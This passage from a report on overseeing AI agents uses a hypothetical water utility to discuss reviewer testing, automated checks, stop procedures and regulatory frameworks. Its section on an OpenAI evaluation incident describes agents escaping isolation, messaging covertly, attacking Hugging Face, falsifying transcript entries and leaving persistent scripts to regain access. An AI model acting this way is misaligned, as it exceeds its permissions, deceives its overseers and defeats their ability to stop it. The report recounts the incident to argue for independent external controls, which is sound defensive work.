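Response time has some experimental support as a sign of careful review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the figures don't show that slower review causes better review. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software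 that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of attention could therefore penalise reviewers who resolve defects.

The utility could use response times to find decisions made too quickly for the operator to have reviewed the proposal. An operator who approves a pump proposal in four seconds can't have compared it with the sensor readings. A long response time is only weak evidence of a review, because the operator may have been away from the desk.

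IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This can reveal someone who approves everything, but the person who rejects the most may be the only one reading the requests. An auditor should examine that person's decisions before asking them to behave more like everyone else.

### Putting known errors in the queue

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to put errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports have long tested security staff this way, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. At the utility, a test could work as follows:

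1. The chief engineer writes a set of bad proposals, such as a speed that is within the permitted range but too high for a main under repair.
2. Software adds one to the queue at a random time, in the same format as a real proposal.
3. If the operator approves it, the software discards it before it can reach the pumps.
4. The software immediately tells the operator that it was a test and explains the error.
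5. The safety team records the result and looks for patterns, such as more misses at night or late in a shift.

The tests should use a false proposed speed but always real sensor readings, because operators also use those readings to run the plant. The tests should stop during an emergency. Someone also has to check that an approved test can't change anything.

Once the utility knows the catch rate, it can use the override rate to estimate how often the agent is wrong:

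**e = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f)**

If operators catch 20% of the tests and never reject good proposals, an override rate of 1% on real proposals implies that the agent is wrong 5% of the time. The override rate should not include tests.

One test a day would take an operator about three minutes. The larger difficulty is that the utility needs many tests to estimate the catch rate precisely. If operators catch 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, but at one test a day that takes more than three months. Results for a single operator will usually be too sparse to justify discipline.

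Testing also affects how carefully operators review. If the agent makes 50 proposals a day and is wrong 0.5% of the time, an error appears about once every four days. Adding one test error a day makes errors five times as common, so operators may pay more attention than they otherwise would. This helps while the tests continue, but the results could overstate how well operators would do without them. Test errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if one engineer writes them all, so real mistakes from the log make better test material.

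Staff may see the tests as a trap and resent them. The utility should tell operators that it runs tests, but not when, and should respond to poor results by first examining workload, screen design and training. If operators suspect that management wants evidence against them, they may start rejecting anything unusual, which would increase false rejections.

### Leaving routine actions to automated checks

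Software can also check routine actions, leaving people with fewer, harder cases. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. Anthropic explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. A separate model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person.

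In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version of auto mode blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work might explain part of that gap.

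These results make a good case for automated checks, but they don't show that people become more careful when they see fewer requests. Yan tested this more directly with a second group of 44 participants. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the participants the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a shorter queue helped. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

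People may also miss the same things as the software. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. Six refusals is a small number, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person will catch whatever the software misses.

Firm limits stop overreach more dependably than another approval prompt. In a third design, Yan let 35 participants set their own rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time. The "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 cases of overreach to which they applied.

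Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The utility should keep its planned human reviews and add an automated check for the 220 less important computer changes. The IT duty manager would still review a random tenth of them, now partly to find out what the automated check misses. This wouldn't save staff time, but the 198 changes that nobody sees in advance would get some scrutiny. The utility should put known errors through the automated check as well, especially if the agent's own vendor supplies it.

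## Stopping the system and returning to manual control

Some of an agent's mistakes will get past both the automated checks and the reviewers, so the organisation also needs a way to stop the agent and carry on without it. In order, staff and their software have to:

1. detect a problem
2. restrict the agent's permissions
3. stop the agent
4. bring the affected systems to a safe state
5. undo harmful changes
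6. run the fallback
7. investigate
8. decide whether to restart.

The order can change in an emergency. If a pump is about to burst a main, the utility should make the pump safe before working out which component caused the problem.

### Triggers for stopping

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring agents as they run, and using fixed rules or a baseline of normal behaviour to trigger alerts or pauses. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. CISA and its co-authors suggest that industrial operators start with fixed limits and move on to detecting subtler anomalies as their procedures mature. For the invented utility, the triggers might look like this:

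| What the monitoring detects | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The ticket component asks for three records in an hour that don't belong to its open tickets | Withdraw its access to customer records |
| The office component changes more than 20 computers in ten minutes | Pause the office component |
| The queue rejects two out-of-range pump proposals in one shift | Block further proposals |
| The agent's report of its work differs from the system logs | Stop all three components |
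| A tank level or water pressure leaves its safe range | Conventional controls correct it, whatever the cause |

The last trigger depends only on the state of the water system, so it works even if the agent's monitoring has missed everything. It also covers broken valves and operators' mistakes.

Triggers can be more sensitive where a false alarm does little harm. Pausing the ticket component for ten minutes annoys a few customers, whereas changing a pump's speed because of a faulty sensor could cause the accident the trigger was supposed to prevent.

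### Restricting permissions before a full stop

The joint agentic guidance recommends "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A restriction is easier to reverse than a full stop, so the utility can restrict an agent on weaker evidence. Because the three components have separate identities, the utility can restrict the office component while the ticket component keeps answering customers. If the problem may have a cause common to all three, such as a new version of the model, the utility should restrict them all.

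A full stop can cause harm if it comes halfway through a task. If someone ends the office component's process while it is updating the payroll server, the server may be left with a mix of old and new software and fail to start. An agent stopped while moving records may have deleted originals that it hadn't finished copying. If an agent is stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, the restarted agent may pay again. Stopping a large pump abruptly can send a pressure surge, called water hammer, through the pipes and burst a main.

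Engineers can reduce these risks before the agent starts work. They can make each change all-or-nothing, so that an interrupted update leaves the old version in place. They can give every payment a unique number, so that the bank's system refuses a duplicate. The utility also needs two kinds of stop:

- **Finish and hold.** The agent starts nothing new, and software outside it lets the current step finish within a short time limit, say 30 seconds.
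- **Cut off.** The agent loses all access immediately, even if this leaves a task half done.

Finish and hold suits an ordinary fault, such as an agent that keeps repeating a harmless task. Staff should cut the agent off if they suspect an attacker, if the current step is causing the damage, or if the agent is working around its controls. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would have finished before a 30-second limit expired.

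### What the frameworks require

Among the main frameworks, only Article 14 of the EU AI Act legally requires a stop function. Once it applies, overseers must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A switch that only cuts the power would therefore not be enough if a sudden halt is dangerous. The Act doesn't specify how fast the stop must work or what should run afterwards. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way to make a system robust.

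The operational technology guidance from CISA and its co-authors calls for every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Principle 4 of the guidance adds that an AI system should "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations. Adding AI to an industrial network, according to the guidance, inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Operators should therefore revise their existing safety and incident procedures to cover those failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI, because procedures written before the AI was installed would not include those steps.

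ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend containment that limits the damage from unexpected behaviour, live monitoring with the ability to interrupt a task, and tested procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. They also advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency gains until security practices mature. Neither set of guidance gives a time limit for stopping the system.

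### Why stopping must not depend on the agent

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the internet. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some found ways to leave messages there and reach the internet through it.

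Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

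Instructions did little to restrain the agents. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely limited what they did. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A monitor that relied only on those transcripts would still have had false information.

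Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, though they don't know which one. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Neither measure required the agents to obey. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the extremely long transcripts, so some details may be wrong.

Some agents left scripts that sent messages after the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. To stop an agent completely, staff must cancel its credentials, end its background processes and clear any storage it shared with other agents, besides ending its run.

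OpenAI concluded that organisations need several independent controls for each of prevention, detection and mitigation. At the utility, a complete stop would work at four points outside the agent:

- The policy service refuses its requests.
- The registry cancels its keys.
- The firewall blocks its traffic.
- The host computer ends its processes.

A message asking the agent to stop can help it finish tidily, but stopping it should not depend on that message. The utility can check this by telling a test agent to ignore all stop messages and then using the four controls to stop it.

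The utility's agent is unlikely to behave as badly as OpenAI's did. OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The outside controls are still worth having because they work just as well against an attacker or an ordinary software fault.

### Reaching a safe state and undoing changes

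The agent's last actions may continue to have effects after it stops. If an operator has approved a pump speed that is too high, the pump will keep running at that speed after the agent is off. The utility could limit this by giving each approved speed an expiry time, after which the conventional controls would return the pump to its standard timetable unless someone had approved a new speed.

A safe state usually lasts only a limited time. For instance, a tank will eventually run dry if its pump stays off. For each system, the utility should write down the safe state, how to reach it and how long it lasts.

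Undoing the agent's changes involves two jobs. The first is to restore an earlier version of the agent, which the joint guidance calls rolling back to "known-good agent behaviours". This requires copies of the old instructions, tool versions and permissions, and access to the old model. The vendor may have withdrawn that model, so the contract should specify how long earlier versions will remain available.

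Staff must also repair the systems that the agent changed, because restoring the agent doesn't undo those changes. CISA and its co-authors advise operators to keep a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when they need to restore from a backup. The backup must be somewhere the agent can't reach. Restoring everything can erase good work. If the agent damaged a customer database on Monday and staff restore Sunday's copy on Wednesday, they lose two days of genuine updates. Staff can avoid this by reversing only the agent's changes, starting with the most recent, but they need a complete log to do so. Before changing anything, staff should copy the logs and the agent's memory, because a rollback can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

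### Who takes over: the example of cars

Engineers have a standard way to describe who takes over from an automated car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. SAE International bases the level partly on whether the driver must supervise the system and whether the driver is the fallback if something fails. The difference is clearest in the middle levels:

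| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver and the system together | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | The system | The system | A "fallback-ready user", usually when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system | The system |

Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces the duties of the Level 3 user, who must be receptive to a request to intervene, respond "in a timely manner", and decide whether and how to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at Level 4 the system reaches that condition itself.

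The 2021 version also recognises some overlap between Levels 3 and 4. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Level 3 system may carry out part of the fallback automatically, and a Level 4 system may alert the people in the car. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether a person or the system is responsible for the fallback, and a better test is what happens if nobody responds.

J3016 assigns the role clearly but uses the phrase "in a timely manner" instead of specifying a number of seconds. The civilian frameworks for agents are vaguer, since they call for a fallback without a standard way to record who or what it is. The utility could assign the role as J3016 does, with one line for each process: "If the agent fails, the conventional timetable runs the pump, and the operator has two hours to review it."

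#### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average in such experiments is typically a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers resumed control faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a screen. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In another review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, takeover alerts were associated with times about 65% shorter.

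These averages can make takeovers look safer than they are. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could be much slower than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. The researchers' analysis also measured how long drivers took, not how well they drove afterwards. Many experiments stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, even though the driver may not yet understand the traffic.

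A control-room operator usually has more time to react than a driver, because most faults in a water network develop more slowly than a collision. But the operator may be on the phone or at another screen, and has to work out which of many pumps and valves is at fault. The utility can use the findings about audible alarms and practice, but it has to measure how long its own operators need to take over.

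### A time budget for an overflowing tank

Suppose an operator approves a bad proposal at the utility, and a pump starts to overfill a tank that is already nearly full. The tank will overflow in 180 seconds. The illustrative times for a manual response are:

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the alarm sounds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Acknowledgement: the operator turns to it | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
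| Diagnosis: the operator finds the cause | 120 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Action: the operator changes the setting and the pump slows | 60 seconds | 215 seconds |

The response comes 35 seconds too late. A better alarm can't solve the problem, because even with instant detection the response would still take 195 seconds. The operator would have to complete the diagnosis in 85 seconds to finish as the tank became full.

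Changing the procedure so that the operator slows the pump before looking for the cause helps more. The response then takes 95 seconds, which leaves 85 to spare. But this works only if someone turns to the alarm within 100 seconds, so an operator who is dealing with another alarm or has left the room for two minutes will miss the deadline.

A person therefore can't be the only fallback, and the tank needs an automatic safe state. A float switch in the tank could stop the pump through a direct connection to the pump's own controls, which the agent can't reach. If the pump takes 30 seconds to wind down, the switch must operate within 150 seconds. Setting it to operate after 120 seconds leaves a 30-second margin. The switch would work whether the agent, the operator or a valve caused the problem.

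With the pump off, the district draws water from the full tank. If the tank holds six hours' supply, the operator has up to six hours to find the cause and restart the pump, so a two-minute diagnosis is no longer a problem. Staff should repeat the calculation for the opposite fault, a tank running low, because stopping the pump would then worsen the shortage.

The time budget should also be based on slow responses rather than average ones. If acknowledgement takes 15 seconds on average but two minutes on one night in 20, the plan has to work with a two-minute delay.

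### Evidence that manual skill fades

A fallback also depends on whether people can still do the job. CISA and its co-authors warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published that year in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4%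 of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. One would also expect this pattern if some centres had happened to have an unusually good few months beforehand.

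Zhou gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed, and it is unclear whether later patients were chosen at random for unassisted examinations. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. There were too few examinations to follow individual doctors. Other measures didn't clearly worsen. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

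The patients also differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised detection. After adjusting for this and other factors, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later period.

The study is a reasonable warning but weak evidence. Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, so the study doesn't show that the AI was a bad purchase. An organisation can benefit from a tool while it works and still be less prepared for when it fails. The utility's operators may be at similar risk if they only check the agent's pump speeds and stop working out their own.

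### Drills and staffing

To staff the control room at all times, the utility must cover 168 hours a week. If each operator works 34 hours a week on average after leave and training, one post needs five people. If the fallback also depends on a second person, such as an engineer who drives to the pumping station, that role needs similar cover, though an on-call rota may be enough.

The workload matters as much as the number of people. Suppose an operator takes three minutes to review a proposed pump speed and ten minutes to work one out by hand. Under manual control, the day's 50 settings would take more than eight hours instead of two and a half. If 20 of them fall between 05.00 and 06.00, that hour would require 200 minutes of work, more than three operators could do in the time.

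No utility would keep three spare operators for this, so the first fallback should be conventional automation. A timetable of pump speeds for each hour and season, with float switches as protection, could run most of the network safely, though less efficiently. The operator would then handle only the exceptions. Five in the busiest hour would take 50 minutes, which one person can just manage.

Drills should test the whole arrangement and time each of the four steps. One drill a week would give each of five operators about ten a year. Some drills should take place at night or during another alarm, and some should include a misleading reading from the agent. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of takeovers miss the deadline, the utility would need 59 successes in a row, which would take more than a year of weekly drills. That is another reason to have the float switch, which engineers can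 test much more often.

Operators also need to practise running the pumps manually. For perhaps five proposals a day, the operator could choose a speed before seeing the agent's. This would take 50 minutes and would also show how often the operator and the agent disagree. CISA and its co-authors suggest teaching staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. Once a month, the utility could switch the agent off for a full shift. None of these frequencies comes from research on pump operators, so the utility should track whether operators' manual decisions get better or worse and adjust the amount of practice.

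### Investigating and deciding whether to restart

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restarted too early. On 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage in the software service they shared. OpenAI paused several evaluations, blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

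OpenAI had fixed the weakness it knew about without understanding how the agents were using the service. OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

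The second response went much further. According to OpenAI, responders blocked the evaluation entirely, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with the family of models involved was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. An organisation can't be sure it has stopped an agent unless it has a list of every copy. OpenAI now decides separately whether each use of the models may resume, and any that do are subject to network restrictions, monitoring and review.

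ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend investigating accidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory, which examines why the controls across a whole system failed to prevent an accident. At the utility, an investigator would ask why the agent proposed a dangerous speed, why the permitted range included it, why the operator approved it and why the alarm left too little time to respond. The answers may lead to changes that don't involve the model.

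The utility could require all of the following before a restart:

1. Investigators can explain the failure and why the existing controls didn't prevent it.
2. Staff have cancelled old credentials and removed anything the agent left behind.
3. A test recreates the conditions of the failure, and the new controls stop it.
4. The fallback is ready to take over again, with its backups restored.
5. The person who accepts the remaining risk approves the restart in writing.

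The first condition may be impossible to meet in full, because the fault may never recur in testing. In that case, the utility should restart the agent only if tighter permissions would make a repeat harmless. The agent should return with fewer permissions and more review than before the failure, and regain autonomy in steps, as its performance justifies.

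## Comparing the frameworks on one example

The six main frameworks lead to similar conclusions about the water utility's tickets and office computers but differ sharply on its pump proposals. The comparison assumes that the hypothetical utility runs its agent as three components with separate identities. An operator approves each pump proposal, the chief engineer sets the range of pump speeds, and float switches protect the tanks independently of the agent.

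### Verdicts on tickets, computers and pumps

Tickets are the easiest case. ASD's ACSC and its partners consider agents suitable for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work, and most questions about a bill fit that description. But they limit agents to non-sensitive tasks, and a customer's record may show unpaid debts or an illness that makes a water cut dangerous. Taken literally, the limit rules out part of the work. The utility could respect it by hiding those fields from the ticket component and sending tickets about debt or illness to staff.

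The Singapore framework allows more, provided the utility tests how the agent handles personal data. IMDA describes a test of agents that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agents included personal details the application didn't need.

The UK code and NIST's documents present no obstacle if the ticket component's access matches its task. The component is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI. The operational technology guidance matters only if operators rely on tickets, for instance to find leaks. In that case, an agent that wrongly closed a leak report as a duplicate could hide a burst main.

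Ordinary updates to office computers are acceptable under all six frameworks if rollback is automatic, but the joint agentic guidance requires a person to approve high-impact changes, such as those to the payroll server. A laptop that engineers use to program the pumps is easy to overlook because it sits among the office computers, but it can change operational technology. CISA and its co-authors tell operators to list the components that rely on AI as well as the AI itself. That list should reveal the laptop, and the utility should then keep the agent away from it.

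Pump proposals are hard to describe as low-risk, so on a plain reading the joint agentic guidance excludes them. The operational technology guidance, which CISA also helped write, is more permissive. It lets operators feed an AI system's recommendations into their existing process for approving changes, and reserves its stronger warnings for AI that controls equipment directly. It is the better guide to pumps because the joint agentic guidance refers readers to it for governance in industrial settings, but neither document removes the low-risk limit.

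The Singapore framework would allow the proposals if a person approved each one. The UK code would allow them if the utility could prove that its operators have the means to oversee them. NIST's documents would allow them if the remaining risk were within the utility's own risk tolerance. Under the EU rules, the answer depends on whether the agent is a safety component.

In the table, "silent" means that the framework leaves the point open.

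| Framework | Responsible person | Permitted actions | Threshold | Approval | Fallback | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint agentic guidance | Organisation assigns risk ownership; silent on which post | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks with least privilege | "Low-risk", undefined | A person, before any high-impact action | Rollback and partial operation; silent on who takes over | Logs, tests and regular audits |
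| Operational technology guidance | Senior leaders commit; humans answer for physical safety | Advice to operators; little direct control; no safety decisions by language models | Operator sets its own; silent on values | A person in the loop for direct control; change management for advice | Conventional automation or manual operation | Log of times, inputs and outputs; tests before live use |
| Singapore framework | Four illustrative groups; silent on who accepts remaining risk | Whatever the task needs | Organisation decides what is tolerable | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Fallback to be considered for catastrophic failures | Test results, permanent logs, audits of reviewers |
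| UK code and EN 304 223 | Duties by role; silent on which post | Only the access the system needs | Operator's own risk tolerance | Silent on which actions; oversight must work if it counts as a control | Recovery plan; silent on who takes over | Evidence for each provision, if the organisation claims conformity |
| NIST's documents | Leaders answer for risk decisions | Least privilege, if the organisation adopts that control | Organisation sets its tolerance | Organisation decides | A way to switch the system off | Records for each adopted control |
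| EU AI Act, if high-risk | Trained overseers with authority | Uses within the provider's instructions; silent on permissions | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Silent for water; overseers must be able to intervene | Stop in a safe state; silent on who takes over | Technical documentation, conformity assessment, logs |

Whichever framework it follows, the utility has to set its own figures for errors, reviewers' catch rate and stopping time.

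### Low-risk tasks or graded autonomy

The joint agentic guidance and the Singapore framework both recommend starting small and giving an agent more independence as it proves reliable, but only the joint guidance limits how far that independence can go. Under the joint guidance, the office component could eventually be allowed to install ordinary updates without review, but success with updates would never qualify an agent to propose pump settings.

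A case study from OCBC, a Singapore bank, shows the difference. Its private banking arm uses agents to read customers' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements, and to draft a memo on the source of their wealth. This work is sensitive, so it falls outside the limit that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend. IMDA, however, presents the case as a good example of limited autonomy because the agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, perform narrow tasks and leave every decision to human reviewers.

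IMDA is more cautious about weak products. It advises against using the open-source agent platform OpenClaw in its supplied form in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or payments.

The stricter limit is the better default for pumps, where a mistake can injure people and human review may miss it. It is too strict for customer service, because nearly every customer record contains something private. The agencies say they are cautious because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, so the limit may loosen, and any exception made now should have a review date.

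### Is a pump proposal a safety decision?

CISA and its co-authors warn against letting language models make safety decisions, but what counts as a safety decision is debatable. The utility could argue that its chief engineer made the safety decision by setting the range of speeds, and that the model only picks an efficient speed within it. But a speed within the range may be too high for a main under repair. The operator's approval doesn't settle the question either, because if operators approve almost everything, the model is effectively deciding.

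As a practical test, engineers could simulate a day on the network in which operators approve every proposal, including the worst ones the range allows. If the automatic protections prevent all injury and serious damage, the model isn't making safety decisions. Otherwise it is, regardless of who approves its proposals.

A utility that fails this test could narrow the range each day to suit the network's state, or stop using a language model to choose pump speeds. CISA and its co-authors advise operators to check whether an established technology already meets their needs. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do, and ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest simplifying or dropping low-value repetitive work before automating it. A conventional optimisation program could probably calculate the pump speeds from tank levels and expected demand, and the language model could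 still summarise the forecast for the operator.

### Is the agent a safety component under EU law?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying AI in a water supply as high-risk. A member state must have identified the utility as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and the AI system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. AI used by a small supplier without that designation would therefore not be classified as high-risk, even though the supplier's mains can also burst.

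#### The case for "no"

The pump component is meant to save electricity, and the Commission excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency. The Commission also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. The float switches support the utility's case on overflowing tanks, but they don't stop excess pressure from bursting a main. To make the same argument about pressure, the utility would need a separate protection, such as a relief valve.

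The Commission's examples similarly classify an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. An AI system that proposes pump changes resembles the traffic-analysis system until someone writes a script that applies its proposals automatically.

#### The case for "yes"

According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would have dangerous consequences, whatever the system's purpose. A system that sets pump speed would qualify if a wrong speed could burst a main. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's chapter on critical infrastructure, which requires a safety component to have a protective function.

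The case for "yes" would also be stronger if the utility asked the agent to keep pressure within safe limits. That is a protective task, and the Commission's examples of high-risk AI in water supply include a pressure sensor in a monitoring system.

#### What human approval changes

According to the Commission, human approval doesn't affect a system's classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose, so the operator's approval alone probably doesn't keep the agent out of the high-risk group. The exemption for preparatory tasks is also unlikely to apply, because the Commission denies it to systems that produce a specific recommendation, and "raise pump 4 to 70%" is a specific recommendation.

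The utility would have a better claim to the exemption if the operator chose each speed first and the agent only checked it. The Commission would exempt a system that flags errors in work a person has already finished, as long as it doesn't substitute a materially different result.

Splitting an agent into parts doesn't avoid the rules, because the Commission assesses linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that supplies demand forecasts to the pump component would therefore share that component's classification. The ticket and office components can stay outside the high-risk classification if they are genuinely separate and contribute nothing to pump decisions. The Commission also excludes AI used solely for cyber security, so an agent that only installs security updates should be excluded.

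#### Planning for both answers

The general part of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May draft predates the amended definition of a safety component.

If the answer is no, the Act adds little for the pump component beyond staff literacy, and the utility should keep a memo explaining its classification. If the answer is yes, the high-risk duties apply from December 2027, subject to the concession for older systems. The utility could cover most of a deployer's duties with controls it needs anyway, but it can't write the provider's technical documentation unless it built the system, so it should ask for that documentation before buying. The Commission points out that a critical entity can demand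 compliance with the high-risk rules in a tender without revealing its status.

For AI in critical infrastructure, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so a buyer can't assume that anyone independent has inspected the system.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could put systems such as a forklift's AI braking outside the high-risk rules. They imagine a braking system that fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would explain why. Their example is machinery, but the objection applies equally to a pump agent that is excluded because its stated purpose is efficiency. The Commission replies that a limited list of high-risk uses spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. That is a fair reason to keep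 the list short, but not to leave out a system whose failure could injure people.

### Published mappings between frameworks

A crosswalk links each requirement in one framework to its nearest equivalent in another. In 2023, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk between the AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The crosswalk predates Singapore's framework for agents, so readers can't use it to confirm the table's entries on approvals or permissions for agents.

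NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile takes a similar approach. Megas and colleagues include examples of "informative references", which link security outcomes to other standards and guidelines, and they asked readers to suggest more. They describe the Profile as an addition to existing frameworks rather than a replacement.

The two sets of multinational guidance list related documents but contain no mappings to them. ASD's ACSC and its partners list the UK code, EN 304 223 and the AI Risk Management Framework as related resources. CISA and its partners recommend three ETSI documents, including the technical specification that preceded EN 304 223, but warn that current international standards mostly suit office IT. That warning supports treating the UK code as a weak guide for pumps, since a vendor could conform to EN 304 223 without having tested its product on industrial equipment.

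*EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) gives a more detailed mapping, comparing 31 items from the Act with Saxton's own set of controls. His controls met 17 items directly and 13 in part, and he deliberately left one out. The mapping is weak evidence because he drafted it with AI assistance and reviewed it himself the next day. It still illustrates a common problem, which is that partial matches are easily recorded as full ones. The utility should note what is missing from each partial match.

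These mappings cover only parts of the table, so its verdicts rest mainly on the frameworks themselves. An organisation should check a framework's current text before relying on a verdict about it.

### Overlap, missing numbers and small organisations

One complaint is that the frameworks make organisations prove the same things repeatedly. IMDA's case study of Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that automates compliance work, gives some idea of how much time this takes. Security questionnaires usually contain hundreds of repetitive questions, and at one large financial institution, answering them by hand typically took more than 100 hours. Cyber Sierra's agents cut that to 15 minutes. In early development, though, the agents gave wrong answers based on expired documents until the company organised the evidence by version and expiry date.

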